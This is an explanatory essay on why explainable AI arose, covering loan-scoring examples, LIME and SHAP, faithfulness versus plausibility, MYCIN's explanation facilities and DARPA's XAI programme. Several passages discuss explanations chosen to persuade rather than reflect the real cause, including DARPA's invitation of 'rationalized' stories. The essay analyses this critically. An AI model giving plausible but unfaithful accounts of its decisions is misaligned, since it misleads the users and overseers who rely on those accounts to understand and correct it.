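# Why explainable AI emerged, and how the people who ask for explanations shape what counts as a good one

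## What explainable AI is and who asks for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace this fairly new label to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense. The need for explanations is older than the label and has come from many groups. Anyone with an interest in an AI system's decisions is a stakeholder, and different stakeholders want to know different things.

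Suppose a bank uses a trained model to assess loan applications and turns one applicant down. The applicant is the affected person, meaning the person the system makes a decision about, who usually does not operate it. She wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what she could do to reverse it. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation and wants reasons to think it is sound in this case. The developer wants to know which applications the model is unsure about, to improve it. The regulator needs to establish whether the system as a whole complies with the law and has little interest in the single refusal.

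Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, worked through a lending scenario of this kind for an IBM software toolkit and chose a different method for each role. The loan officer sees similar past applicants for comparison. The refused applicant receives an explanation based on the features of his own profile. A bank executive, who cares about the model's general behaviour, receives a simpler model that imitates the complex one. The first two explanations are local, meaning they concern a single prediction, while the executive's is global and describes the model as a whole.

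Martens and colleagues separate two questions an applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict defaults accurately from proxies, facts that accompany a cause of default without being one. The applicant may therefore get a correct explanation of what the system did and still learn nothing about her finances.

Researchers have given many reasons for wanting explanations. Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou (2020), in *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)*, reviewed 64 papers and found motives that included trust, legal compliance, fairness, accountability and the detection of bias. Few of the papers considered what might keep stakeholders from understanding the output. In practice, a few reasons are more common than the rest. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers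 and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust, 18 wanted to debug a model and three mentioned compliance with regulations.

### From written rules to learned weights

Many early AI programs, such as the 1970s medical system MYCIN, drew their conclusions from if-then rules. A lending program of that type might refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their yearly income, and the bank could answer an applicant by printing the rule. For a learned model, developers choose a general mathematical form and a training procedure sets the numbers in it, so nobody writes such rules.

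The application enters the model as a list of numbers, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job. In logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, the computer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default between 0 and 1. The bank refuses applications whose probability is above some threshold. To train the model, the computer repeatedly runs it on past loans, compares its outputs with what the borrowers did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A neural network repeats a similar operation in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the result on. After several layers, the effect of income can depend on debts, employment and every other input, and no single weight has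 to correspond to an idea such as "too much debt".

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) contrasts two kinds of credit-scoring model. A person with some expertise can follow logistic regression from its formula, but the layers and nonlinear steps of a modern neural network make its workings hard to follow. Managers can defend a logistic regression to executives, shareholders and regulators, but can no longer do so with deep networks, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme. A model can also be opaque because a company keeps it secret, and *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls such a model a "black box" even if it is simple enough to understand.

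### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response is to avoid the black box by using an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a sum with few terms. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the model gives its output, usually by a separate method. With this approach, the bank keeps its neural network and runs a second program to explain what the network did.

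Rudin thinks this second program is a mistake wherever the stakes are high. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the original model, and the bank could discard the network and use the explanation. Any explanation worth having separately must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. An explanation model that agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases misdescribes it on the other 10 percent.

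The usual defence of black boxes is that they predict better. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give the tension between accuracy and interpretability as the reason for their post-hoc method. Rudin disputes that the tension is general. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, such as the data in a loan application. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and far larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct errors in the data. Her case is strongest for lending and weakest for language models, where post-hoc methods are often the only option because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, no interpretable-by-design form is known.

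### LIME and Shapley values

The most commonly used post-hoc methods are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to the output. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used one, and together they named 16 techniques.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, rests on the idea that a complicated curve looks almost straight from close up. To explain one refusal, the software makes many copies of the application, changes some of the entries in each, and records what the bank's model outputs for every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original and capping the number of inputs the linear model may use. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. They show, for example, how far high debts pushed this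 application towards refusal and how far a long employment record pulled it back. LIME does not use the internal workings of the bank's model, so it works on any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs. The explanation holds only for applications close to this one, and if the bank's model bends sharply even there, a linear model will not fit it.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) gives the analogy: the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It then reveals the entries of the application one at a time and records how far each revelation moves the expected prediction. The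 order matters when inputs interact or overlap, so the method averages over all possible orders. If revealing the income first lowers a score by 10 points, and revealing it after the debts lowers the score by 4, then in a model with only those two inputs the Shapley value of income is minus 7. The values always add up:

prediction for this applicant = average prediction + sum of the contributions of all inputs

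Lundberg and Lee showed that only one attribution of this additive kind satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must receive zero, and an input's contribution must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more. This gives SHAP a firmer basis than LIME, whose inventors chose its weighting by judgement. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software normally estimates SHAP values rather than calculating them exactly, and Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same application can produce different lists of important features.

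Meeting the mathematical conditions also does not guarantee that an attribution is what the applicant wanted. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that an age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards rejection. A counterfactual explanation, which states what changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, would tell the same applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if they had been 50 or younger. The applicant cannot change their age in response to either explanation, though both might interest a lawyer.

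### How people explain things to one another

Around the time these methods appeared, the computer scientist Tim Miller asked what philosophers and psychologists already knew about explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on a survey of more than 250 publications and found that explanations between people are contrastive, selected and social.

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?". Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out. The applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may mean "rather than approve me", "rather than refuse my colleague, who earns the same" or "when you approved me last year". Each version needs its own answer. Low income may explain the refusal, but not why the colleague was treated differently, since both earn the same.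 That answer has to cite a difference between the two files, perhaps a missed payment. Miller argues that this can make explaining easier, because finding a difference is often easier than listing every cause. However, software has to discover or guess the foil. He suggests, as one option, comparing the case with a normal one by default.

Some philosophers do not accept that every why-question has an implied foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions are about a plain fact and need a full causal account. A regulator's request to understand an entire lending system seems closer to this kind of question than the applicant's request does.

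People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from many, preferring what was abnormal. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals are a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere, although both were necessary, because oxygen is present at every launch. In the loan case, the bank's lending limit and the applicant's three recent missed payments may both have been necessary for the refusal, but only the missed payments set this application apart. Statistics alone do little to satisfy people. A student who asks why she scored 50 percent in an exam gains little from learning that most students did, and a loan applicant gains as little from learning that the bank refuses most people with her score.

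Explanations are social in that the explainer adapts them to what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about a man named George who had assaulted someone in a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the partner didn't know. By the same logic, a loan officer who knows the bank's lending limits needs only the unusual facts in the file, while the applicant may need to hear about the limits too. In another experiment, irrelevant details about a student weakened the effect of the relevant ones on people's predictions of his grades, which is a reason not to send a refused applicant a table of forty attributions just to be safe.

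These studies are mostly about how people explain human actions and everyday events to other people. It is reasonable to hypothesize that their results carry over to software. At the time, Miller knew of no study that had used people's cognitive biases to choose which causes an AI system should present.

He criticized most researchers in the field for relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had already argued in *Explainable AI* that the experts who understand models best were designing explanations for themselves, a situation they described with the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase "the inmates running the asylum". They examined the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain, one built its method on such research, and four tested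 their explanations with data from human studies.

That scan was deliberately light, but larger counts have given similar results. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7 percent. They searched titles and abstracts, so they missed papers that mention a user study only in the main text. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11 percent included user studies, while 77 percent proposed a new method.

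### Faithfulness and plausibility

Testing explanations on people is not enough to evaluate them, because a false explanation can still convince people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

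Martens and colleagues give a lending example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. The bank attributes a refusal to "employment stability", which its model never used. The applicant might then spend two years in the same job before applying again, to no effect. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", a word from the message headers, occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was absurd as an argument about religion, but it was informative about the classifier, and its absurdity exposed the fault.

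Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An improvement in users' performance also proves little about faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting showed nothing about the model's reasoning. The same caution applies to inherently interpretable models. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight the words of its input, inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg accept, as Rudin does, that a post-hoc explanation always loses something. They conclude that researchers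 should measure degrees of faithfulness and decide how much is enough for a given use.

Stakeholders' interests can conflict. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. Such an explanation could suit a bank that wants applicants to accept its refusals, but not an applicant who wants to know what happened or a developer looking for a fault.

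Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but never sufficient, and the other requirements they set depend on how the explanation will be used. Others put more weight on the reader. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations that were technically correct but poorly suited to their readers led those readers to rely on a system when they should not have. In a study that Miller reports, people given different tasks preferred different kinds of explanation for the same facts. Researchers have not settled whether the properties of a good explanation are fixed or depend on who asks and for what purpose.

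## MYCIN: explanations for physicians

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a computer program that advised physicians on which antibiotics to give a patient with an infection. It was an expert system, a program that applies knowledge collected from human specialists to problems they normally handle. A physician typed answers to questions about the patient and the laboratory results, and the program printed the likely organisms and a recommended treatment.

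MYCIN began as a plan for a program that would warn of inappropriate prescriptions, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the group's 1984 book about the work. The medical student Edward Shortliffe, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the clinical pharmacologist Stanley Cohen realized that such a program would need as much medical knowledge as a specialist, and that it could then give advice itself. They wrote the knowledge down as if-then rules, partly because the physicians in the group could follow a chain of rules and criticize it. Their first grant application, in October 1973, already listed explanation as a goal.

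### Reasoning backwards from a goal

According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, the original program had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives rule 9 as an example. It applies to an organism that is round and negative in a Gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria by how they take up a dye. Under the rule, these findings are strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the genus Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between -1 and +1 that expresses how far the findings support the conclusion.

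MYCIN mostly used backward chaining: it started from a possible conclusion and looked for facts that would establish it. Suppose the goal is to find out whether C is true. The program looks for a rule with C in its then-part and finds "if B, then C", so B becomes a subgoal. Another rule, "if A, then B", makes A the next subgoal. If A is something the physician would know, such as a laboratory result, the program asks for it. Every question therefore came from a rule that the program was trying in order to reach some goal.

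### From a debugging aid to WHY and HOW

The first explanation facility was a command called RULE, which Shortliffe added to help the programmer find faults. It displayed the rule behind the current question in the programming language LISP. At the group's weekly meetings, people noticed that the same rule in English would give a physician part of the reason for the question. Translation was fairly easy because the rules used only 60 basic functions. The programmers wrote an English template for each function and the software filled in the blanks, so nobody had to write a new explanation for each new rule. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's own history, reports that MYCIN's explanations went no further than this when the first journal article appeared in 1973.

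At about the same time, Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an essay that greatly influenced the group. He had worked on a program that advised on acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry doubted that this was enough to make such a program useful. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, "it must be able to explain the reasons for its actions", in terms a physician could understand. He thought experts needed to see the facts and steps of a deduction to correct them, and to find out easily what the program knew about a subject. Gorry was thinking of experts who would help build the program, but the Stanford group thought that physicians who only used it would need explanations too.

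RULE did not meet Gorry's standard because it showed only a single rule, not the chain of rules around it. Randall Davis, a graduate student, replaced it with a WHY command and added a HOW command. Both relied on a history tree, which recorded each goal in the consultation, the rules the program had tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. Some later planning agents similarly keep records of their decisions.

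Scott and colleagues print an exchange that shows the two commands at work. The physician has answered 14 questions, and the program now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. This part of the tree links the question to the goals above it:

identity of the organism ← rule 3 ← category of the organism ← rule 37 ← caught in hospital?

Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The word could mean several things, so the program first prints its interpretation, that the physician wants to know why this fact is important. It then prints that the fact will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria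 that includes E. coli. This explanation is rule 37 in English, with the conditions already settled listed separately from the one still open.

If the physician asks WHY again, the program moves up the tree to explain why the category matters. It displays rule 3, which uses the category to identify the organism. By repeating WHY, the physician can reach the topmost goal of the consultation.

Every statement in the program's replies is numbered, and the physician can move down the tree by typing HOW and a statement's number. For the organism's use of oxygen, the program reports that rule 27 gave evidence of 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question at which the physician entered the result. The chain ends with that result, which the physician can check against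 the laboratory report.

Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, which the program interpreted using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and 50 sentence patterns. Some of these questions were contrastive in Miller's sense, with the physician supplying the foil. When a user asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. It found only rule 33, which did not apply because it required a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

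These explanations came from the same rules and records that produced the advice, so they were highly faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. MYCIN did not need a separate model, such as the one LIME builds for a neural network, to approximate its reasoning.

### What physicians said they wanted

The group had given explanation this much attention largely on intuition. In 1980 Randy Teach, an educational psychologist, joined the project and helped test that intuition. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing and filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were the 41 percent who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians in the surrounding community.

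The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The average ratings included these:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
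| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | -0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

Physicians ranked the ability to explain first and rated freedom from wrong diagnoses as unimportant. The low rating does not show that they were indifferent to accuracy, because the statement they rated described a program that is never wrong, and no human consultant can offer that either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, as long as it could also explain itself and was easy to deal with. In rating the statements, physicians never had to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better.

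The sample was not typical of American physicians. More than half the respondents had signed up for a course on the subject, and almost all had ties to a university. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty, although elsewhere in the chapter they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Their confidence has some support, because academic and private physicians did not differ significantly in what they demanded of a program, even though they had different expectations of what computers would do to medicine. Half of the course participants answered the questionnaire again after the course. Their demands had risen from an average of 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

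A more serious limitation is that the survey measured only what respondents said they wanted. Of them, 46 percent had no experience with computers, and many were imagining a kind of program they had never used. The survey did not test whether they would read the explanations during a busy day in a clinic, or make better decisions because of them.

### What the rules left out

In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the group went through questions that MYCIN had answered badly. The program did not keep track of the dialogue, so users had to state each question in full, without referring to earlier ones. It also misinterpreted questions, since even a simple one could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come earlier in the dialogue. One member, Jerry Wallis, responded with a prototype that adjusted the detail of its explanations to the user's expertise.

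William Clancey encountered a deeper problem when he tried to teach medical students MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. A practising physician often needs only a reminder of a rule, but a student may never have seen it. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey works through a rule that forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. He had puzzled over this rule since his first months on the project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but could not understand why the rule was correct.

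MYCIN could display this rule and the goal it served. It could not give the medical reason, which runs roughly as follows:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug is deposited in growing bones → the permanent teeth discolour → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

The program gave the right advice without these steps, so nobody had entered them. They are the same for every young patient, so an expert doesn't need to go through them each time. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could explain it only slowly and tentatively.

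The missing reason matters in unusual cases, because someone who knows only the rule can't judge how much harm breaking it would do. If an infection might kill a child, for example, a physician who knows that the rule against tetracycline protects the child's teeth can decide to break it.

Adding reasons to a rule raises the problem of where to stop, since a complete account of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand. Most are content to hear that the drug discolours teeth, and do not ask why black teeth are undesirable. This fits Miller's finding that people select a few causes instead of giving them all. However, a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students had long learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in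 the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited the idea, but it still worked as a memory aid.

Clancey called the reasons behind a rule "support knowledge" and distinguished it from two other kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left implicit. "Strategic knowledge" is a plan for ordering goals and questions, such as considering the common causes of a disease before the rare ones. To follow that plan, a program also needs the causes classified as common or rare. Clancey called such classifications "structural knowledge." MYCIN had rules about E. coli, but nothing in its knowledge base stated that E. coli is a bacterium.

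Some of this knowledge was implicit in the rules. Rule 535, about alcoholism and meningitis, checked that the patient was over 17 before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. Its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the age requirement looked like any other piece of medical evidence. The certainty factors were similarly unclear because they often combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment. A physician who saw 0.2 beside an organism could not tell how much of the number came from each.

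Some of MYCIN's behavior had no medical reason behind it. When several rules applied to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because rule 535 came before rule 543. That would be a faithful explanation of the order of the questions, but it would not help a student learning to diagnose meningitis.

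Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the knowledge base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy separate from the medical facts. They needed many hours with the rules' original authors to work out what the rules meant. Clancey also describes a program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

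### Keeping the reasons for a program

At MIT, William Swartout was working on the same problem with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In the spring of 1979, he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask it questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which its explanation routines could have told them. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given this reason. Another was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady.

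In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout showed why translating the program's code into English would never answer the question about the temporary reduction. The old program's account of how it had checked a patient's thyroid described adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Much of this was bookkeeping, and the text never plainly stated that the program would lower the dose. The medical reasons were missing because only the programmer had needed them. Swartout compares the program to a cook, who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

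Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program and recorded how it did so. He gave it causal facts about the heart. For example, low potassium and high digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. He also gave it general principles of treatment. One was that if a finding makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if the patient has it.

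XPLAIN began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it down into more specific steps until it reached operations the computer could carry out directly. To anticipate poisoning, it searched the facts for anything that fitted the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both did, so it wrote a check for each. It produced a working program and a tree that connected each step to the goal, principle and facts behind it.

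When a user asked why the program requested the potassium level, the program drew its answer from this tree. It printed that it was anticipating digitalis poisoning, explained how low potassium and digitalis could both lead to fibrillation, and said it would lower the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that compared calcium with potassium, because it kept track of what it had already explained.

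If a programmer had written such answers by hand, someone might later have changed a step without updating its text, and nobody could have anticipated every question. XPLAIN produced the advice and the justification from the same source. The justification was still only as good as the medical facts Swartout had entered, which covered just three of the factors that increase sensitivity to digitalis. He showed the improvement by comparing old and new explanations side by side, but did not report a trial with physicians. He also did not address the problem of unclear terms.

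In the 1980s Clancey treated such a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but by 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which should record how the previous version fell short in use. He thought people could produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances changed. On this view, the tree in XPLAIN records the reasons its builder had at the time, and a physician might have good grounds to reject them.

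### Five purposes of explanation

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, gives five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders and users need to understand the program's knowledge and reasoning to maintain it and use it well. Debugging was the original purpose of the RULE command. Education matters partly because people who learn something from a program are likely to use it again. Acceptance depends on convincing potential users and managers that the program's conclusions are reasonable, while persuasion means convincing a user that they are correct.

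The chapter presents these purposes as compatible. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do to patients, so they have to understand a recommendation well enough to answer for it, and sometimes they need persuading that it is appropriate. The chapter argues that both require seeing the program's knowledge and reasoning.

Understanding a recommendation can lead a physician to reject it. Suppose she types HOW, discovers that the program's conclusion depends on a Gram stain result she entered wrongly, and decides not to follow the advice. The explanation has helped her understand the program and correct an error, but a designer who judged explanations by how often physicians accepted the advice would count it as a failure. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", but did not discuss what to do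 when the two conflict.

The conflict had little chance to arise in MYCIN because the software translated the rules it had used into English, whether or not they were convincing. A program that chose explanations for their effect on physicians could have offered the explanation that bacteria eat glucose, even if it had not used that fact.

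## The DARPA programme: explanations for people who work with AI

MYCIN could explain its advice because people had written its rules and the software could translate them into English. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, produces no such rules. By 2015 it had transformed tasks such as recognizing objects in photographs, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to plan a programme on explaining deep learning systems. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who ran and evaluated the programme, recall in their retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021) that the agency spent a year consulting researchers before it called for proposals in August 2016.

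DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes the problem of explainability as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems could print a trace of their reasoning, but they were expensive to build and coped badly with real-world complexity. Learned models worked better but were harder to explain.

DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. An intelligence analyst uses a program that searches large collections of video, images and text and recommends items to investigate further, such as footage of two trucks loading. Many recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which to cite as evidence in a report. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, on missions and decides afterwards which missions to give it in future. Both are responsible for relying on what the software recommends or does. Unlike someone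 refused a loan, they also use the same system repeatedly, so what they learn from one explanation can affect how they treat the system's next decision.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that these users would want to ask an AI system. They would ask "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" about a single decision. They would also want to know when the system succeeds, when it fails, when they can trust it, and how they could correct a mistake.

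"Why not something else?" is a contrastive question in Miller's sense, and MYCIN could answer some questions of that kind. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands could not answer the question about failure, because they concerned only the consultation in progress. To answer it, an explanation has to cover situations that have not yet arisen.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) told applicants that the user would be an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning. The system should convey its uncertainty. Its explanation had to give the user an understandable rationale, but did not have to persuade her that it was correct. DARPA separated understanding from persuasion, which the MYCIN group had treated as compatible aims. It did not require teams to adapt explanations to what each user already knew, although Miller found that people do this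 when explaining things to each other.

### Eleven teams and three strategies

The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven technical teams, a separate team of psychologists and an independent evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. Five of the technical teams worked on recommendations for analysts, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Each had to build an explainable model and an interface to present its explanations. Gunning expected each technical team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year.

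DARPA outlined three strategies for making learned models explainable. One of them, deep explanation, changes a neural network, or adds a second one, so that people can understand part of what happens inside it. A team at Raytheon BBN Technologies, for example, matched individual units of a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The system could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

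Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. DARPA's examples of these models included lists of if-then rules learned from data, and models of cause and effect.

Model induction keeps the original model and approximates it with a simpler one. DARPA cited LIME as an example. A team at Charles River Analytics did something similar with a network that detects pedestrians. They looked for the network's representations of concepts that people use, systematically included or removed those concepts, and built a causal model of how each one affected the output.

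As part of model induction, DARPA also invited techniques that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such a story could be plausible without being faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. An analyst might then accept a recommendation for reasons the system had never used, and learn nothing about when the system would go wrong.

The psychology team, based at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, included William Clancey, who had studied the gaps in MYCIN's rules. DARPA asked the team to summarize theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model, a program that would predict how effective an explanation would be. In their literature review, Mueller and colleagues urged researchers to evaluate how well the person and the machine perform together, and not just how well each performs alone. The team also helped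 the evaluator choose what to measure:

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The user's own rating of how complete, useful and accurate the explanation is |
| Mental model | The user's understanding of the system and ability to predict its decisions in new situations |
| Task performance | The user's success at the job the system supports |
| Appropriate trust | The user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to |

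The evaluation plan compared four conditions. Some participants would use the new system with an explanation for every decision, some with partial explanations and some with none. Others would use a state-of-the-art conventional system that could not produce explanations. The conventional system let researchers check whether a team had given up accuracy to make its model explainable.

### Accuracy against explainability

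DARPA had reason to expect such a loss. In the call, it described "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, since deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees were explainable but less accurate. Gunning illustrated this with a graph that placed neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. He labelled it "notional", meaning that the positions reflected general impressions, not measurements. If the trade-off held everywhere, a military operator would have to choose between a system that made fewer mistakes and one whose mistakes were easier to notice.

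Rudin denied that it held for structured data, and the programme's managers were also less sure of it by the end. Gunning and colleagues report evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggest this is because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from, which can lead it to represent the world more effectively.

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation, Turek, the programme's last manager, gives the example of Guided Zoom. A neural network classifies a picture, for instance as one of several similar types of aircraft. A method originally developed for explanation then finds the parts of the picture that the network relied on and compares them with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two do not match, the software can correct the classification. With this check, accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures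 of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft.

These modest gains came from adding an explanation method to a deep network. They are evidence against the idea that explaining a model must make it less accurate, but they do not show whether a decision tree could classify aircraft as well as a deep network, the comparison in DARPA's graph. Gunning and colleagues caution that explainable techniques may not perform better in every case.

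### Results from 12,700 participants

Researchers in the programme ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. They guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through it alone, many on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Turek concludes from these studies that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions and refer to a report on the first round of evaluations, from May 2019, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence for each one was.

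One study addressed the users' question about failure. A team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program's decisions about collapsed lungs by showing radiologists examples of the scans it had learned from. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's decisions than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Someone who can predict a program's decisions can anticipate its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

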